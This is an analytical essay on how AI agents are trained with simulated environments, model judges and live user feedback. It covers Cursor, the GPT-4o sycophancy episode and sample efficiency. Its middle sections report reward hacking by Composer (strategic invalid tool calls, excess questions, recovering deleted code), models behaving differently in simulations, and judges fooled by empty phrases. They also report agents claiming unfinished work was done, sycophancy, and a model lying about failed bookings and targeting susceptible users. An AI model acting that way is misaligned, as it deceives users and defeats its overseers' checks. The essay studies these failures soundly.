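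One of Patel's examples is a court case. It has a clear result, but the verdict may take years, and no one can rerun the trial with a different opening argument to see whether the verdict changes. Current training methods need many attempts, so a single result is of little use.

Patel's test case is computer use, where an AI agent uses ordinary programs and websites. Live sites block repeated practice, and copying them took a lot of labour. Patel expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies by itself.

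Researchers now use AI to build training environments. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that built, tested and repaired 182 applications in 12 categories. On average, 91.5 percent of the test tasks worked. *MintAct* (2026) uses coding agents to create environments, and trains on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 of them. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) shows that open models alone can build the environments, the tasks and the programs that check them. In *Fara-1.5*, the replica sites reset their databases between attempts, so an agent can safely practise actions it couldn't undo on a real site.

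A generated site can look right and still not work, so *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) adds a verification step, which it applies to 500 generated sites ranging from shops to government services. Even a working copy leaves things out, because these methods simplify complex real environments, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

#### How good agents are at computer use

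By late 2026, the best agents could do most short computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4 percent on OSWorld, a standard test whose tasks take fewer than 30 steps on average. It scores 75.7 percent on the newer test in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divides more than 300 tasks into more than 2,800 intermediate goals. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that three models scored 98 percent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models worked only from screenshots and used mouse clicks and keystrokes.

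Longer tasks are still difficult. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250 steps on average, and most involve several programs. OpenAI reports partial-credit scores of 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which also cut the time per task from about 75 minutes to 40. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9 percent with partial credit, but only 41.7 percent under strict scoring. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so the result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

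Rare mistakes can explain much of the difference in success rates between short and long tasks. An agent with an independent 0.35 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step would finish about 90 percent of 30-step tasks (0.9965³⁰), but only about 42 percent of 250-step tasks (0.9965²⁵⁰). Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so they probably make mistakes on more than 0.35 percent of steps.

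Patel's prediction has held up well so far. AI learned to build copies of software, and computer use improved quickly. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on copies, since the models also got better at reasoning and at reading screens. OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 websites that run on the testers' own computers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will do as well on live sites.

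A company can copy an office's email program and reset it a thousand times for practice, but it can't copy or reset the people who use it. A colleague who receives a rude message will remember it, so the repeated practice runs would have to use simulated colleagues.

### Whether skills spread beyond checkable tasks

Amodei's hope that RL will generalise from mathematics and code to other work has some experimental support. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The team then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Those trained with RL also did well in other subjects, whereas those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

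This suggests that the training method matters, and that trial and error on one narrow subject can help with others. It doesn't settle Amodei's case, because the other subjects included coding and science questions, which a computer can also score. Progress on uncheckable work is hard to measure because researchers still have to score it somehow. If they use a model as the judge, the apparent progress may be an error in the judging.

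Gains can be uneven within a single checkable subject. With its extra training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 percent in algebra, but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean checks proofs in all three equally well, so a reliable score was not enough to make AlphaProof equally good at them.

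In physics, too, agents are better at solving problems than at choosing them. Chandra and colleagues report that when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team formed these impressions during its own work and did not measure either effect. Still, if skill at calculation automatically brought good judgement about what to calculate, agents that solve 49 out of 50 problems should have better judgement than this.

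### Training on a model's own judgements

When no program can check the work, developers can have a model judge it. In *MintAct*, a language model decides whether a computer-use agent has completed each task, and that decision determines the reward for RL. This can improve a model for a while, but several experiments have found it can also go badly wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and RL rewards the attempts that gave it. If 18 of 32 attempts give the right answer, training makes that answer more common. But if only 10 are right and 14 share the same mistake, training strengthens the mistake. Voting therefore works when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

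In these experiments, the model's reasoning improved at first, and so did the quality of its votes. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI graders improving in this way. But after prolonged training, performance suddenly collapsed. The reward measured only agreement among the model's answers, and a model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every question.

Some of the early gains from this kind of training may also have little to do with the judgements. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the small mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with good and bad rewards, then measured the change on a test of 500 problems:

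| Reward during training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

Rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers, but random rewards did nearly as well. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities that the model already had. The bad rewards often failed to help models from other families. Experiments on this one family are therefore weak evidence that a model can teach itself something new by judging its own work.

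A separate judge can fail too, even when it has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges often accepted responses with no content, such as a single colon or the phrase "Let's solve this problem step by step". In one training run, the model being judged learned to write little more than such phrases, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The team largely fixed the fault by training a new judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings. This worked because they knew what the trick was, but a more capable model might find one that its developers don't recognise.

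Agents' reports on their own work are also unreliable. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, the best agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway. A developer who rewarded such reports would train agents to sound confident.

Developers can detect a collapse by keeping some tasks with known answers out of training. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy on those tasks falls, they should stop training. They can produce these tasks inside the data centre for mathematics and much of programming, but for legal advice or the price of coffee, the answers have to come from people who followed the advice or bought the coffee.

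## What feedback from users can and cannot teach

Users usually react to a model's work long before they know the result. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a web page that sometimes loses a shop's orders. The programmer reads the agent's change and accepts it. If people keep the new code for a month instead of rewriting it, that is better evidence that it works, because they have had time to see it run. The eventual outcome is whether the shop stopped losing orders.

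Only the outcome is ground truth about the task. It is also the slowest signal, and often the hardest for an AI developer to obtain, because the shop's order records don't pass through the programming tool. Approval usually isn't a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the user gives it before seeing the outcome. Later behaviour can also mislead. The shop may delete a good repair because it no longer needs the page, or keep a bad one because nobody has noticed the fault.

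The makers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, measure both approval and later behaviour. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's program after fixed intervals. Cursor's makers also use a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the agent did its job. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, and pasting in an error report suggests that it didn't.

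Pull requests are a signal closer to the outcome, because a change usually must pass review before it joins the shared code. In June 2026, Cursor found that about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Of these requests, 67 percent succeeded after one-turn conversations and 59 percent after the longer ones. But a successful request shows only that the project accepted the change, and the changed page may still lose orders.

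Code can also survive for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed about 649,000 lines from 2,794 successful pull requests in 215 open-source projects, and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. This is evidence against the idea that agents write disposable code, but weaker evidence that the code is good, since programmers may leave alone code they never need to open.

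### How Cursor trains on live use

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to Smith (2026). Cursor's best-documented work on live training came earlier.

It began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and that it handles over 400 million requests a day. The user either accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it, so the company gets feedback almost immediately.

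In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore gets the highest reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Training follows the policy gradient, a standard formula in RL:

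∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. J is the average reward. Training with this formula makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula applies only to suggestions from the current version, so Cursor must release each new version before it can collect data for the next. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

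The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. For the same amount of programming, the new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Tab had mainly learned from users when not to make a suggestion, which it could hardly have learned from finished programs.

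#### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger model that edits files and runs commands as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor updates it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
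3. The training procedure calculates how to adjust all the weights, and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant losses, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time and compares the results. In the test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent. The largest improvement was in latency, which a computer can measure without asking users.

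Cursor still trains Composer mostly in simulated programming environments. It also uses live data because users are much harder to simulate than computers. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there, for example by trying tricks that raise the reward. Live use avoids this problem too.

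#### Two ways that Composer gamed its reward

Live training also led to reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing. Composer would have edited far less often if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

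Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" for the training system. This is plausible for code that fails as soon as someone runs it. However, Cursor noticed the excess of questions through its own monitoring, which also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that automated monitors caught the model recovering deleted code from leftover files during simulated tasks. User feedback adds most when users notice a failure that the developer's software can't detect.

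### How much traffic live training needs

A gain of 2.28 percent is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose 30 percent of edits persist, with one edit per session, and an update raises this by 2.28 percent in relative terms, to 30.684 percent. The difference is d = 0.00684. For the usual standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, meaning that the test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and misses a real change of this size 20 percent of the time, statisticians use the rule of thumb

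n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

which gives 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.00684², or about 72,000 sessions for each version. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether their 2.28 percent is relative. If it means percentage points, about 6,500 sessions per version would be enough.

A service with a million sessions a day could collect the 144,000 sessions it needs for both versions in under four hours. An office with 20 programmers who each run 10 sessions a day would need 720 working days, or nearly three years. In a month of 20 working days, the smallest rise it could detect would be from 30 percent to about 34 percent. These figures are optimistic because they treat sessions as independent. One programmer's sessions tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people.

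Gains from single updates are even harder to detect. If the 2.28 percent gain came from ten equal steps, each would be a tenth as large and would take a hundred times as many sessions to confirm, about 7.2 million per version. Cursor can release updates every five hours because it only needs to confirm that each one has done no serious damage, and it can measure the improvement over a longer period.

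Training has a similar problem with noise. A developer can compare 16 or 128 attempts at a simulated task, but a real user's request produces only one. If the user is unhappy, the developer can't tell from that one attempt whether the answer was poor or the task was too hard for any model. Jackson and colleagues therefore need large batches of data before they see progress.

Another reason live training is "pretty inefficient," Cassano told Sequoia Capital, is that Cursor takes all the data for a step from the current version of the model, so many of its processors sit idle while the company waits for users. Cursor also can't create a model from scratch this way, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to improve it, so it has to make the model good through simulated training first.

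GitHub also uses feedback from programmers. *The road to better completions* reports that this feedback led to changes in the models behind its Copilot suggestions, and that "accepted and retained characters" rose by 20 percent. This measure combines whether programmers accept suggested text with whether they later keep it. GitHub does not necessarily update its models' weights from live reactions the way Cursor does.

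A team without many users has to find a substitute for their feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training using a language model instead of programmers to score each suggestion from 0 to 10. A small open model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, passing the 6.5 scored by a version about 20 times its size. But a model also did the scoring in the final test, so the result doesn't show that programmers would accept more suggestions.

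### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows what can go wrong when a developer relies on users' approval. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

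OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People's ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and memory sometimes increased sycophancy.

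The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poor protection because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will probably favour it. OpenAI could have learned more from a measure not used in training, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to measuring how the advice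 turned out, though a person can remain satisfied with bad advice for years.

### Experiments with training on user reactions

Researchers had anticipated this kind of failure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) described training on human feedback as a possible source of manipulation and noted that authoritative wording can lead people to approve wrong answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and gave feedback, the team trained the model on that feedback, and the updated model then met new users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

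In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. They rated the conversation before they could have found out that they had no ticket. In another setting, users who were considering something harmful asked for advice, and those who went ahead had a good experience at first. The model learned to leave out the risks, because this led more users to go ahead and then rate the conversation highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second setting is unrealistic.

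#### Targeting susceptible users

The most worrying result concerns a therapy-like setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while it treated almost everyone else properly. Treating the two groups differently earns more positive feedback than treating them the same. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, and the other 980 only for honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs-ups, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that recognises each group and gives it what it rewards gets all 1,000.

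Williams and colleagues told the model that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent, which made those users easier to identify, but the effect also appeared without such labels. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

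Two remedies had mixed results. The team added ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training mix, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather, a tactic that a filter would have more trouble catching.

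The users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead the people judging them on factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower than in the simulations, but paid judges should be harder to target than users, since a model usually has no information about the judges.

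#### Gains from ordinary conversations

User reactions can also improve a model without obvious harm. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT, for messages in which a user corrected, clarified or complained about a reply. A model rewrote each reply in response to the user's message and was then trained to prefer the new version. This uses more information than a thumbs-down does, because a message such as "Could you provide more details?" also indicates how to improve the answer.

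In a second method, a model summarised each user's preferences from past conversations. It then wrote 64 answers to a request, a reward model ranked them by these preferences, and training reinforced the best over the worst. Both methods produced models that were better at following instructions and adapting to individual users. People who compared the answers broadly confirmed this.

Average accuracy on four reasoning tests also rose, from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, but this gain came from simulated users' feedback, because Jin and colleagues had no suitable real conversations about hard problems. The simulated users pointed to the step where a solution went wrong, which human experts had already marked in an existing collection. Real users who need help with mathematics may not know which step is wrong.

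In the main experiments, the team kept only the users' messages and had a Llama model fill in the replies, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. This weakened the test, because some complaints were then paired with replies the users had never seen. The method still worked, which is encouraging, but feedback on the model's own replies would be a better test.

Filtering was essential in these experiments because users' messages are noisy. *WildReward* (2026), which also draws on WildChat, found that users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a request. Of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 percent contained no explicit feedback and 17 percent were negative, leaving about 1 percent for praise. Jin and colleagues counted far more feedback, mainly because they included indirect feedback such as reworded requests. In their analysis, users try again with some correction or clarification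 in 26.5 percent of all their messages, or about 36 percent of those after the first. A developer can get more data by using this wider definition, but will more often mistake a user's change of mind for criticism.

The positive results and the manipulation experiments are compatible. Jin and colleagues used feedback mostly to correct visible shortcomings, such as missing detail, and removed rewrites that scored worse than the original. Williams and colleagues repeatedly optimised a model for approval in situations where approval conflicted with the user's interests. Both kinds of situation arise in a real service, and developers can't tell them apart from a thumbs-up alone.

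### Who gives the feedback

Even honest feedback comes disproportionately from heavy users. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that a median programmer produces about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, while someone in the top 1 percent produces 30,000 to 40,000. If every line counted equally, one such person would influence the training about as much as 45 median users. The developer can limit each person's influence, but that leaves less data to train on.

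Programmers' experience also affects what they accept. Cursor found that junior programmers are more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, and senior ones are more likely to accept code from agents. The same edit can therefore get a different reward depending on who sees it.

Users also want different things. In the WildChat data, Jin and colleagues found that about half of users preferred long, informative answers and 36 percent preferred short ones. A model that learned only from average ratings might give everyone long answers. Learning each user's preferences solves this problem, but it also lets a model identify the 2 percent of users who reward harmful encouragement.

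#### When users change

A model can also change how its users judge it. Gergely reports that the share of Cursor's programmers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual check rose from 10 percent to about 40 percent in a month, around the time stronger models appeared. Suppose programmers reject a fifth of the changes they check and keep everything they don't check. If they go from checking 90 percent of changes to checking 60 percent, the share they keep rises from 82 percent to 88 percent, even if the code is no better than before.

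That apparent gain is about three times as large as the one Cursor reported for Composer 1.5. An A/B test would avoid this mistake, because users of both versions would have become less careful. But it couldn't restore the information lost when fewer people read the code. Fewer bad edits would receive a penalty, so training would do less to discourage them.

Users might also become better teachers. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that a model learns from it. Some would presumably use that knowledge to push the model towards behaviour that harms others, a risk Williams and colleagues mention.

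### Why each update needs new tests

A model trained online may have different weights a day after it passes its safety tests, and each update can change behaviour the developer did not intend to change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company had watched live use for two days before the problem was clear, and the full withdrawal took about another 24 hours. A developer that released a version every five hours would have produced nine more in those two days, each partly trained on conversations with a faulty predecessor.

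Frequent releases also make test results harder to interpret. A developer that released an update every five hours and tested each one at a 5 percent significance level would get a false alarm about once every four days, even if none of the updates changed anything. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real problems.

Old tests can become unreliable too. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the company accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A developer that learns from live use must keep its test questions out of the training data and add new tests when users find new failures. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release that failed on this behaviour even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more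 weight to experts who try a model by hand. Live training therefore requires more human judgement from the developer, although the feedback is free.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Cursor's later announcements put more emphasis on other kinds of training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model is rewarded for rebuilding it so that the program's tests pass.

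Cursor also gave Composer 2.5 written feedback on particular mistakes, because one bad action among hundreds hardly affects the reward at the end of a task. For example, if the model called a tool that did not exist, the training software inserted a list of the available tools at that point. It then trained the model to act the same way without the list as it would with it. Unlike this feedback, a user's thumbs-down doesn't show where the work went wrong.

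Cursor and SpaceX's AI division jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with agents. Users supplied this data, but the model learned from it before release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes model-written data and a wide range of simulated tasks, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes longer RL weighted towards problems that take many hours. None of these announcements mentions training on users' live reactions. Cursor may still be doing it, but it evidently credits most of the improvement to other methods.

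Longer tasks make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. Composer usually got a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone all day gets at most one a day. If 10,000 users each reacted once an hour over an eight-hour day, a developer would collect the 144,000 sessions from the earlier example in under two days. If each user reacted once a day, it would take about 14 days.

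Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be "crisper", because the user judges a complete result. If this doubled the measurable difference between two versions, the developer would need only a quarter as many sessions and could finish in less than four days. But the user would still judge the work on the day it was done. If the shop needed three months of orders to find out whether the repair worked, a developer on a five-hour cycle would have released more than 400 newer versions by then.

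## How much a model can learn from the little data one job supplies

A model that learned as a person does might need only three months of orders. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a new employee takes in about 2 million words in 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of work, and by then usually knows the job. If a model could learn the job from 2 million words, an employer could supply them by letting it follow one worker, and the need for outside data would hardly slow AI down. If the model needed a thousand times as much, a developer would have to follow a thousand workers. That is possible for call-centre work, but not when only one person knows how a factory schedules its repairs.

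### How people and models compare

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many. Patel's own ratio of nearly a million assumes a training set at the top of the current range. Both ratios exaggerate the gap for a single job, because a model learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages from those tokens, while a person learns one or two trades.

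Patel argues that even after this general education, models need more examples and practice than people do to learn a new skill. AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while a programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up a new language. During RL, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice.

Larger models need less data, but size alone won't close the gap. Under the widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law, a model's prediction error is

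L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fitted to experiments. If a developer divides computing power between N and D in the best way, the size term A/N^α equals β/α times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1 + β/α times as large for the same error. With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it would need (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people are on a different curve altogether.

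*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that prior knowledge explains much of why people need less data than deep learning models. It describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects, people took over 20 minutes. Steven Byrnes objected in a comment that prior experience can't be the whole explanation, because no existing algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

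Today's models also start a new task with a lot of knowledge, so a fairer comparison for a job is how quickly a trained model learns something new. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple video games, counting each step as a sample. The games had hidden rules and showed coloured squares in place of recognisable objects, and 32 people learned to play them. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen received the same information as text, plus some general hints, and kept their earlier moves and reasoning in context. The best model needed about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time, while two RL agents that learned each game from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. *PlayTrain* (2026) found a similar gap on other games, where RL agents needed 1 million steps in one game and 81 million in another to match what people scored in 100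 seconds.

The reasoning models were worse than people at using what they had discovered. After a first win, people won the same level again in a median of 32 steps, while the models took 45 to 88. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one. The best model also solved fewer levels than people did, 65 percent compared with 75 percent by the paper's main count.

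Newer models have overtaken people on a harder test of the same kind. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a sample is one action in a game that the player has never seen. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a typical number for people who completed the level as first-time players. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01.

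Frontier models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra then used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97 percent, although several smaller models were still below 6 percent.

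A frontier model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person. But these games respond at once to every action, and the score doesn't include the time the model spends thinking between actions. A job also requires a learner to keep improving from one task to the next. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) tested this by having people and language agents play the same games repeatedly, so each sample is a whole game. The agents that revised their own strategies improved less steadily than people did, and their gains were less lasting. The paper came out in August, before the latest models.

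### Longer sessions and better notes

The simplest way to use this ability at work is to keep the session going. Patel's comparison of storage, in the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, shows what this would cost. For every token in its context, Llama 3 70B keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers, or 163,840 numbers in all. At two bytes each, they take up about 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits. The model's weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens:

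70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives Patel's ratio of about 35 million.

This ratio compares how much storage each token takes, not how much the model learns from it. If Meta had trained the same model on a tenth of the text, the weights would have held 0.75 bits per token and the ratio would have fallen to 3.5 million, but the model would have known less. Keeping a job's data in context would still take a lot of memory. Six months of words, or perhaps 2.5 million tokens, would take up about 820 gigabytes in Llama's context, nearly six times as much as its weights. A recording of the worker's screen for 1,000 hours, at Patel's rate of a million tokens an hour, would take about 330 terabytes. By early 2026 several companies offered contexts of 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer, which is nearly enough for the words but not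 for the recording.

Notes take up little space, but they can leave out something important. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

A model can also benefit more from general lessons drawn from its past attempts than from the complete record of them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new problems fell from 75.1 to 70.5 percent when it was given its own earlier attempts at mathematics problems to read. When it instead read only the general lessons it had drawn from those attempts, its accuracy rose to 77.4 percent.

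A collection of notes can lose old lessons as it is revised over time. *ESCROW* (2026) describes an agent that follows a bank of written rules, which software revises using feedback from a company's real use of the agent. In a replay of four successive 15-day periods, each with 210 cases, the success rate on older cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 because new revisions brought back problems that earlier ones had fixed. The rate stayed near 0.84 when the system kept the old cases and tested each revision against them.

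Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that better systems for managing context will be enough. Transformer quotes Lambert as arguing that if developers keep scaling, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Lambert points out that hardly anyone has collected the full context of their job in a form a model can read. By one estimate, everything Lambert has published in an AI newsletter totals only 500,000 tokens, which already fits in a model's context.

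The two ARC results support Lambert, because changing the software around the model removed nearly all of its shortfall. But a writer's archive is a favourable example for him, as code was for Amodei. Much of what the factory's repair scheduler knows is not in any archive, so a model would have to learn it on the job and retain it.

### Writing a session into the weights

Patel's preferred route is to train the lessons of a session into the model, and the leading method is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose an accounting firm tells its AI assistant to record one client's train tickets as marketing, not travel, because the client goes to trade fairs to find customers. The method works as follows:

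1. The training software runs the model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a new task and the context of the earlier session, including the correction. The "student" sees only the task.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, both roles calculate probabilities for what should come next.
4. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
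5. After many such tasks, the firm can delete the session, and the student should behave as if it could still read it.

Ye and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ].

Here, x is the task, c is the context, y is the student's answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The student is π_θ, with weights θ, and the teacher is π_T. E is the average over tasks and the student's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q.

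If the student gives "travel" a probability of 70 percent and "marketing" 30 percent, and the teacher gives them 20 and 80 percent, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. If training moves the student to 30 and 70 percent, the divergence falls to about 0.03.

As in DAgger, the student practises on its own answers so that the corrections cover the mistakes it actually makes. The method needs no score for the outcome, and it gives feedback on every token, whereas RL often gives a single score for a whole attempt. However, the student also learns the teacher's errors, so if the firm's correction was wrong, training builds that mistake into the student's weights.

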